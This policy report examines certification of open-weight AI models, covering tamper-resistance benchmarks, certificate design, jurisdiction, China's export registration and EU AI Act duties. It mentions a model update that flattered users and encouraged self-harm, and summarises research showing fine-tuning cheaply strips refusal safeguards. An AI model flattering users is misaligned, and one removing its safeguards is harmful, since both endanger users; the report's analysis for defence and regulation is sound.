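# Jurisdiction and mutual recognition in certifying open-weight AI models

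## What a certificate for open weights would state, and whose would count

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and much of the code, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source".

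Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Most of this fine-tuning is harmless. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model on its contracts. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are behaviours the developer has trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack.

A developer can change or withdraw a closed model, because the model stays on its servers, but it cannot do this with weights it has published. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and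 colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI rolled back a 2025 update of its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but it had no way to do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, among them DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Governments that worry about such models might want them certified, as aircraft and electrical goods already are. A certificate is a formal statement by a named body that a specified product met a stated requirement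 under a stated test. For open weights, the requirement would be that the safeguards hold up when someone tries to remove them. Because one upload reaches every country, each government would have to decide whether it has good reason to accept a certificate from another government's laboratory.

No government appears to issue certificates for open-weight models as of December 2026. The United States has a voluntary review of frontier models before release, but it reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

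### Tamper resistance

Tampering is any deliberate change to a model's internals. Fine-tuning is the best-studied kind; others are pruning (deleting parameters), merging two models, and quantization (compressing a model by storing each number with fewer bits). Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive such changes. It has no absolute value, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Makers of safes have a similar problem and rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands named tools.

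So far the ratings would be low. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten adversarial training examples, costing under 20 US cents, compromised a model's safety training. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

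In *TamperBench*, the broadest comparison, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. They scored the attacked model's answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full, specific and convincing compliance. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Results were no better in smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters.

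### What the certificate has to name

The trade in ordinary goods has settled terms for this, set out in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A test produces data but doesn't judge whether a product meets the requirements. An attestation is a statement, made after a review of the data, that the product meets them. It is called a declaration if the manufacturer makes it and a certification if an independent body does. Accreditation is a further check on the certifying body's competence.

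A developer's own declaration would be the cheap option. Carnahan and Phelps say this suits products whose failure would do little damage, or markets with adequate penalties and a way to remove bad products. Nobody can remove a published model from circulation, so the case for an outside certifier is stronger for open-weight models than for most goods.

A usable certificate for an imaginary "Model H" might read as follows.

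- File: the model's eleven weight files, each with its cryptographic hash.
- Safeguard: refusal of requests for help with cyberattacks.
- Attacker's budget: full access to the weights, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, 40 attempts with different settings.
- Test: no attack that leaves the model at least 90% of its capability score lifts its harmfulness score above 0.2.
- Date: 1 December 2026.
- Issuer: a named laboratory, and the body that accredited it.

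Whether a model earns a certificate depends mostly on the attack budget the certificate specifies. Hossain and colleagues tested a specially tuned version of a defence called Booster on the model Qwen3-8B. It cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, but no defence in that trial held the score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack. An honest certifier could therefore pass or fail the same file, depending on the budget it chose. Researchers also measure budgets in different units, such as tokens of training data, steps, computing power and effort, and a limit in one unit does not convert neatly into another.

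A certificate would need to describe the safeguard just as carefully. A content filter outside the model is worthless as a certified feature, since a user can delete it. Refusal is a trained behavior. A more fundamental safeguard, which some developers use, is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But Casper and colleagues report that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone put a textbook or scientific paper in its prompt. A certificate for data filtering would therefore have to state whether it assumes the attacker has a search tool, which could supply such texts.

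The capability condition in the test line guards against counting an attack as a success when it also wrecks the model. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The condition also guards against crediting a developer for resistance achieved by making the model less capable. The TAR defence lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one.

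The certificate would also state a date. Certifiers of physical goods keep a certificate valid through surveillance, for instance by sampling products from shops to check that the factory still makes what the laboratory tested. A weight file cannot drift in that way, but people discover new attacks, so an unaltered model that passed in December may fail in March. The certifier can then withdraw the certificate, but doing so does not remove existing copies of the model.

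### The hash, and the copies outside it

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. Anyone who downloads Model H can compute its hashes and compare them with those in the certificate.

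The tools for this exist. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the publisher lists every file of a model with its hash and signs the whole list with one digital signature. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs each model version in its own catalogue this way. The signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. A certifier could sign the same list together with its verdict.

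Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes its weights, so the file hashes change and the certificate no longer applies. Saving identical weights in another format also changes the hashes if they are computed over files or pieces of files, as they are in Sigstore's *model_signing* library. A failed match shows only that nobody has certified this copy.

Tamper resistance is unusual because the certificate attaches to the original file but covers how hard it is to make a dangerous altered copy. It does not certify that any particular copy is safe, even one made with good intentions. Hossain and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores.

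People who rent a model from a hosting company have a further difficulty, because they never see the file. *Attestable Audit* (2026) outlines a possible remedy, though it was designed for secret weights. Auditors test the weights "as given" inside protected hardware and link the score to the weights' hash. Later, a server whose code outsiders can inspect reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. A customer of an open-weight host could use the same method to check that the host is running the certified file.

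### One release, four grounds of authority

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains Model H and uploads it on the same day to an American and a Chinese hosting site. A start-up in Lagos downloads it and runs it on its own servers. A firm in Berlin also downloads it, fine-tunes it for customer service and publishes the result. Someone then uses the Berlin firm's version to break into a hospital's network in Manila.

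China can claim authority by origin because the developer is established there and must obey Chinese law. China's export registration rule is based on this ground. Origin is the only ground that lets a state regulate the model before publication, when a refusal can still keep the weights private. After publication, this authority can affect the developer's next model but little else.

The United States can claim authority over the hosting site on its territory and could order it to take Model H down or list only certified models, but the Chinese site would still offer the files. Hosting can also mean running the model for paying customers, which any company with servers can do because the weights are public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) makes this point and names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks. Those companies are easier to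 regulate than a file because they have offices, contracts and money to lose.

Germany and the European Union can claim authority by market, because someone offers the model or a product built on it to people there. The EU's AI Act takes this approach. German and EU regulators can easily reach the Berlin firm, but Gomes identifies a gap in the rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes so little computing that it falls below the threshold. Nigeria also has a market claim, but its practical position may be weaker, since a government without much computing power of its own would struggle to repeat the tests. Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud regions, 30 of which have the graphics chips that AI needs. Countries outside that group rely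 most on open weights, and would probably also be the most reliant on certificates issued by others.

The Philippines can claim authority because the harm happened there. Its courts could try the attacker or hear a suit against the Berlin firm, but only after the damage is done, and only if they can identify and reach the defendant. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable.

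A certificate would serve a different purpose for each of these authorities. It could be a permit to publish in China, a condition of listing on the American site, a condition of sale in the EU, and evidence in a Manila courtroom that the developer took care. Some law has to give the certificate these effects, because it doesn't have them on its own. The IEC, the standards body for electrical technology, notes in its definition of attestation that the assurance an attestation gives does not itself carry a legal guarantee.

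### Three depths of recognition

Governments can avoid repeating work by relying on each other's, though how much they delegate varies. For example, suppose a Chinese laboratory attacks Model H and measures a harmfulness score of 0.3. Suppose also that China's rule allows scores up to 0.4, while Germany's allows them only up to 0.2.

If Germany accepts foreign test reports, it trusts the laboratory's competence and takes the figure of 0.3 as accurate. It still decides for itself whether to accept the model, and after applying its own limit, it rejects it.

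If Germany accepts foreign certificates, a Chinese body may also make the decision, usually against Germany's requirement or one that both countries share. Model H still fails, but now a Chinese certifier has to fail it, and Germany relies on the certifier's honesty. This is what mutual recognition usually means. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish agreements between governments, which suit legal requirements, from arrangements that certifying or accrediting bodies make among themselves. Working systems exist for the security of IT products and, in another form, for aircraft designs.

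Under equivalence, Germany accepts that China's rules as a whole protect people as well as German rules do, even though the specific rules differ. Model H then enters Germany with its score of 0.3.

World trade law contains versions of these ideas. Article 6.1 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* encourages members to accept each other's test results and certificates if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equal assurance. Under Article 2.7, they need only give "positive consideration" to treating foreign rules as equivalent. In both cases, the importing country decides whether the foreign system is good enough. The agreement deals with goods, so it is doubtful that it applies to a free download.

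### When one pass is enough

Open weights put pressure on that discretion, because a country that rejects a certificate may receive the model anyway. Suppose ten countries each appoint a certifier, each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe model with probability 0.1, their errors are independent, and a single pass is enough for release. All ten catch the model with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35. The chance that at least one passes it is

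1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

If certifiers each catch nine unsafe models in ten, err independently, and any one certificate is enough, an unsafe model submitted to all of them has a 19% chance of being certified with two certifiers, about 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. A developer who knows which certifier is lenient and applies there is more likely to get an unsafe model certified than one who picks a certifier at random.

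If all ten certifiers must agree, an unsafe model is released only when every one of them errs, which happens once in ten billion cases. But if each certifier also wrongly fails a safe model with probability 0.1, about 65% of safe models are never released. A quorum looks far better on paper. If five passes out of ten suffice, about 0.16% of unsafe models are released and about 0.015% of safe ones are blocked. But this rule would be hard to enforce, because a country whose own certifier had passed a model would have to hold it back until four others passed it too. All of these figures also assume that the developer needs a certificate. If its home country doesn't require one, it can release the model whatever the ten certifiers decide.

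Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, and each follows its own judgement, the group acts more often than it should. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that sensible actors would not simply follow their own impression. With ten certifiers, one certifier's pass changes the outcome only if the other nine have failed the model, which is strong evidence that the tenth has missed something. It should therefore set a higher bar than it would alone. The objection is sound for certifiers that care about the common result and know how many others are judging, but weaker for one that wants to help a national champion.

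Independence is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. Certifiers would probably use the same few public attack kits and harmfulness scores, and so miss the same weaknesses. The published TamperBench results, for example, cover refusal-based safeguards and mostly small models. Casper and colleagues write that researchers studying tamper resistance have concentrated on fine-tuning and explored merging and pruning much less.

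If each certifier's error rate stays at 0.1 but half of it comes from a flaw in a shared test that misleads all ten at once, the chance that at least one certifier passes an unsafe model drops from 65% to about 45%. The chance that all ten pass it rises from one in ten billion to about 5%. Ten matching certificates would then be little better evidence of safety than one good certificate. Mutual recognition encourages certifiers to share a test, since governments accept each other's certificates most readily when the certifiers all run the same one.

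## China's export registration for open-weight releases

China has the strongest claim to jurisdiction based on origin over open-weight models, because most of the capable ones come from Chinese companies. It began to assert that claim on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers China's controls on technology exports, and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies must now register before they export any of 40 listed technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

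The ministries also proposed adding the same 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The registration duty is law, but the catalogue change is still a draft.

### The duty and the draft

The registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until a revised catalogue comes into force. It also covers exports that a company had started but not finished on 16 October. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. Exporters register on MOFCOM's online platform.

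That list does not mention publishing weights. The closest item is licensing, since developers usually publish weights under a licence that lets people in any country use them. But the registration form includes fields for the recipient and the destination country, and a public upload has no particular recipient or destination. The list seems to have been written for ordinary technology contracts.

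The public could comment on the draft catalogue until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The announcement sets no date for a final version, and none is known to have appeared by early December. If the ministries adopt the draft, exporters will need a licence for 26 restricted technologies and will not be able to export the 14 prohibited ones.

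MOFCOM's spokesperson explained the plan on the day of the announcement, in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson called the revision routine, because the ministries have changed the catalogue several times since 2001, and said it targeted no particular country.

### Which models the draft restricts

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the thresholds for large models on 22 October. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the draft would restrict a model if it meets any one of these tests:

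- Its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is among the top ten in the world.

The limit on parameters matters because the limit on computing power would miss many large Chinese models. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Suppose Model H has 3 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them per token, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training then takes about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the limit, but the model is well above 2 trillion parameters. Real models cross that line too. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article from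 August, gives 3.5 trillion parameters for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Exporters must judge for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology. A developer knows its model's size and can estimate its training computation. It is harder to establish whether the model ranks in the top ten, because rankings disagree and new releases could push it out within weeks.

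None of these tests concerns a model's safeguards. A huge model would be restricted even if its safeguards were excellent, while a small model that answers every dangerous request could be exported from China freely unless another entry in the catalogue covered it.

Training data can matter regardless of the model's size. China's data law regulates "important data" and, more strictly, "core data", which bears most directly on national security and the economy. Stan reports that the draft would restrict models trained on important data and ban the export of large models trained on core data.

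The draft would also ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and mutate it (rewrite it, typically so that security software no longer recognises it). The spokesperson warned that non-state or hostile groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The draft would restrict, but not ban, the export of technology that uses AI to discover software vulnerabilities. Defenders also need such tools to find flaws before attackers do.

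It is unclear how far the ban applies to general-purpose models. A strong open-weight model can write malicious code once someone removes its refusals, so a broad reading would stop most of the releases that have made Chinese AI popular abroad. The spokesperson said that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export, and Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models since October. Both facts suggest that the ministries have purpose-built tools in mind. But under that narrower reading, the ban does not cover general-purpose models that become dangerous after release, which is the problem tamper resistance is meant to solve.

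### Open release gets the lightest licence

The spokesperson also explained how the draft would treat the different ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the developer files |
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Export licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
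| Offers it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Outside the controls |
| Runs a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |

Treating public release more leniently is odd if the purpose is to limit risk. A company needs an export licence to install Model H for one hospital in Lagos, but the licence is automatic if it releases the same file to the whole world, and the hospital can then download it anyway. The spokesperson said the easier treatment was meant to support an open-source ecosystem for AI.

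MOFCOM exempts online access from the controls because, in its view, the technology itself does not move. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the new rules did not give the company its first access to foreign markets. By contrast, the American order against Anthropic in June led the company to switch off online access to closed models.

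The draft also excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the rules do not cover models that companies have already open-sourced, and future open releases get automatic licences.

Under these provisions, the control applies only once, at first release. If Model H crosses a threshold, the company in Hangzhou must register it before uploading the weights. Once the catalogue is in force, the company must obtain an automatic licence instead. After the upload, MOFCOM requires nothing from the start-up in Lagos, the firm in Berlin, or a Chinese company that wants to install the public version for customers abroad.

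Once a model has been uploaded, MOFCOM can affect only the developer's next model, as with any jurisdiction based on a model's origin. The usual solution would be a careful check before the upload, but the draft allows almost no delay for one.

The spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. This help could matter for a private installation, where the exporter knows the customer's country, but it makes no difference to a public upload, because every country receives the same file.

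### Who has registered

Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had "successfully completed the registration process and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". This is the best evidence that the authorities treat an open release as something to register, but it comes from a single account with ties to the state. Stan reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

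The post's wording is also stronger than the announcement's. The announcement describes companies registering but doesn't mention any right they receive in return. If the companies did obtain rights, the ministry may be treating registration as an approval and could presumably withhold it, though the post might just be loosely worded. The quoted sentence also names companies but no particular model, so it does not show whether DeepSeek would have to register again for its next release.

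There appears to be no public information on whether Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai has registered. The announcement does not provide for a public register, so the lack of a report is little evidence either way. Two of the companies have published models since the duty began. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 22 October, while the draft was open for comment. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

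Moonshot's release is the clearer case. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as large as Kimi K3, it exceeds 2 trillion parameters, and Moonshot should have registered before the upload. Outsiders have no obvious way to check whether it did, but the hashes in a certificate would let them.

### What registration examines

The exporter gives MOFCOM basic information about itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, as well as the expected value of the export. These are the main items in MOFCOM's description, and the full form may contain more. None of these items concerns refusals, attacks on the model or test results, and the announcement sets no pass mark and names no laboratory.

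The entry for intended use is the part of the registration most like a certificate, but for open weights it gives almost no information. A developer can write "research and commercial applications" but can't know what people who download the weights will do with them.

The spokesperson said the purposes of the duty were to learn about demand for these exports, manage them better and guard against potential risks. Guarding against risks could justify a safety check, and the ministries may run one that they have not made public. A thorough check is unlikely, because DeepSeek and MiniMax finished registering within six days of the announcement. A check like the comparison by Hossain and colleagues would take 360 attack runs per model, and they tested models hundreds of times smaller than the ones the draft restricts. The authorities could have tested the two companies' models earlier, but there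 is no reference to such tests in the announcement or the spokesperson's answers.

Registration is not an attestation in the sense used in conformity assessment, because nobody states that the model meets a requirement. A foreign government that accepted a Chinese registration would learn only that the exporter had reported itself to MOFCOM, and would have no test result to compare with its own standard. There is also no obvious forum for agreeing on a shared standard, since China is not a member of the main international network of AI testing institutes.

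A registration may be more useful to foreign businesses. A company in Berlin that builds products on DeepSeek's models has reason to care whether DeepSeek can legally release the next model, and registration is some evidence that it can.

### Safety rules at home

China does examine AI services for safety, but for a different purpose. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that service providers must complete security assessments and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop the technology without offering such a service.

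A company that only publishes weights for foreign users therefore falls outside these rules. Most large developers also run a chatbot in China, which needs a filing. But the filing covers the chatbot service, which can include filters that run on the company's servers and are not released with the weights.

China's domestic rules may still affect the models that foreigners download. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's rules for domestically hosted services are unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring, and that developers build some political discipline into the weights before release. A user abroad may therefore get a refusal that exists to satisfy Chinese regulators, though fine-tuning can remove it, as it can any trained refusal.

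Enforcement has concentrated on content. In April, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, directed local authorities to sanction popular apps such as Jianying and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated material, according to Mills.

A second set of documents deals with open models more directly. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each year since 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the 2025 version, Framework 2.0, about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control over AI. TC260 replaced that version in September 2026 with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, whose preface warns of more automated and larger-scale cyberattacks.

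Neither version of the framework is legally binding. In the television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. The interviewer added that the new version draws red lines around downloading and using open-source models. Those red lines concern people who take weights from elsewhere, not a Chinese company's decision to publish its own. The framework also has guidelines for developers, which a company that publishes weights abroad can follow but has no legal duty to.

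Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the regulator's technical centre, said in September that China urgently needed routine professional testing of safety guardrails, along with tests for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported Wang's remarks alongside those of Li Yangchun, a researcher at a Chinese cyberspace institute. Li described a three-layer evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

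That could become the basis for a certification system, with the third parties as certifiers. Wang's remarks are good evidence that it does not yet serve that purpose for safeguards. If routine tests of ordinary guardrails are still lacking, a standard test of whether those guardrails survive fine-tuning is unlikely to exist.

### What developers decide for themselves

Without such a test, safeguards in Chinese open weights depend largely on the developers. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026).

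The new model is much better at hacking than the one it replaced, even with the material removed. Filtering lowered the score by about a tenth, but general improvements between the two versions raised it by far more. This is not surprising, since a model that is good at programming and long tasks already has most of what an attacker needs. Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on rare facts.

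Moonshot's statement is a declaration as defined in the first section, because the manufacturer is reporting on its own product. It is useful because it gives figures for the model with and without the measure. But the 81% describes the model as Moonshot released it, and anyone with the weights can train the missing material back in. A certificate of tamper resistance would have to report the score after such an attempt and how much training the attempt used.

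The announcement is very unlikely to have caused the removal, because it came only a week before and developers choose training data long before release. Private pressure is conceivable. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported closed-door talks between officials and AI companies since June. It named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) among the participants, but not Moonshot.

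Alibaba, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights and said the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026).

There is little evidence that the new export rules led to this decision. Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, and a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host. The rules give closed models a small advantage, since foreign customers can use Qwen4-Max through an API without an export licence. But licensing is automatic, so a closed model avoids little more than some paperwork.

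### Support for openness, or a switch

Chinese leaders have repeatedly said they favour open models, and have mostly acted accordingly. In July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The leaders of Chinese AI laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society. The draft gives open releases the easiest licence available, and two companies completed registration within a week.

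Webster also lists several good reasons for China to keep releasing open models. They put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They let developers with too few chips reach users they could not serve from their own data centres. They also undercut the high prices of American companies while Washington is trying to hold back Chinese AI with chip controls.

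On the other reading, the announcement matters for what it would allow later. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. Once large models are in the catalogue, the ministries could stop open releases by ending the automatic licence, without creating a new system. According to Gradient Flow, the options under discussion before the announcement ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October measures are close to light registration, but they also set up the procedure that the strictest option would require.

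One objection to this reading is that Beijing never needed a catalogue to stop a release. Webster points out that the government can prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Beijing does have that power, but a published rule also gives MOFCOM advance notice of releases by companies it might not be watching, and a legal basis for informal instructions.

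The two readings describe the present situation in the same way but differ on how long it will last. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided. In the same July speech, Xi also asked for "security and controllability", and Chinese policymakers regularly call for both openness and control without saying which takes priority.

Webster doubts that political dissent will lead China to tighten controls on open-weight models. People in China must verify their identity to get online and to reach an audience there, and the hardware to run the strongest models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars, so a dissident with an uncensored model would still be easy to trace. Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. The draft's ban on malicious-code technology and its restriction on tools that find vulnerabilities are consistent with this view.

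If such an attack came from a modified Chinese model, the government could withhold licences from the most capable models, which the new procedure makes easy. It could instead demand proof that a model's safeguards survive tampering, but it would first need the tests that Wang called for in September.

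## European Union rules for models offered on the EU market

The EU can regulate a model because it is offered to Europeans, even if China can also regulate it because its developer is Chinese. Article 2 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments the EU made to the Act in July 2026, shows no change to this rule.

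A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a first upload to a public repository from which people in the EU can download the model. The developer then counts as the provider, rather than the company that runs the repository. So when the company in Hangzhou uploads Model H to an American hosting site that Europeans use, it takes on duties under EU law even if it has no office, employee or paying customer in Europe.

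A developer could argue that giving model files away is not a commercial activity, but DeepSeek and Alibaba would struggle to do so because both sell access to models they also give away. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### An open model below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, is a convenient model to take through the Act because DeepSeek disclosed the necessary figures. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the estimate used above for Chinese models, its training took

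6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. DeepSeek-V3 generates language and its training took 33 times the threshold, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to it.

Articles 53 and 54 exempt open-source models from several duties. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for any of this. The developer may still sell optional services, such as access to a hosted copy, as long as the free version remains fully usable.

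DeepSeek has released its main models since early 2025 under the MIT licence, which meets these conditions. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B probably does not, because it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence. The European Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which avoids this problem.

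Developers may restrict dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate to the risk. It is less clear whether they may forbid users from removing safeguards, because the Commission also expects a licence to let anyone alter the model freely. A developer that forbids their removal by contract might therefore lose the exemption.

The exemption leaves a developer with two duties, neither of which concerns dangerous capabilities:

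| Duty | Open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes |
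| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

DeepSeek does not have to meet even the two remaining duties for V3 until 2 August 2027, because it released the model before the rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The 2027 deadline probably applies to V3.1 too, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 after training the V3 base model further.

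### Above 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Model H took about 1.4 × 10^25, so the presumption applies and its developer loses the open-source exemptions. China's proposed limit is about seven times the amount used to train Model H.

The Act does not set a number of parameters at which the full duties begin, although Zhang (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article on Chinese developers' choices in Europe, gives a cut-off of 70 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and still falls below the Act's training-compute threshold.

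The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the training compute threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to plan their computing power by then. It could therefore learn about Model H months before the upload, whereas MOFCOM's registration duty begins only with the export.

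Some capable models stay below the threshold. A developer who trains a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, need not count the computation used to train the large model. The Commission can still designate the small model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can also designate a model whose developer failed to notify the Commission.

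A developer may contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the computation suggests. It can't do so by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model's risks still need managing. Even a perfect certificate of tamper resistance would leave Model H in the systemic-risk category, and the developer could use the certificate only as evidence that it is managing the risk.

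The Hangzhou company would also need to appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before the model reaches the market (Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Friedl (2025) points out that the EU already requires foreign companies to appoint representatives under its data protection law and several other regulations.

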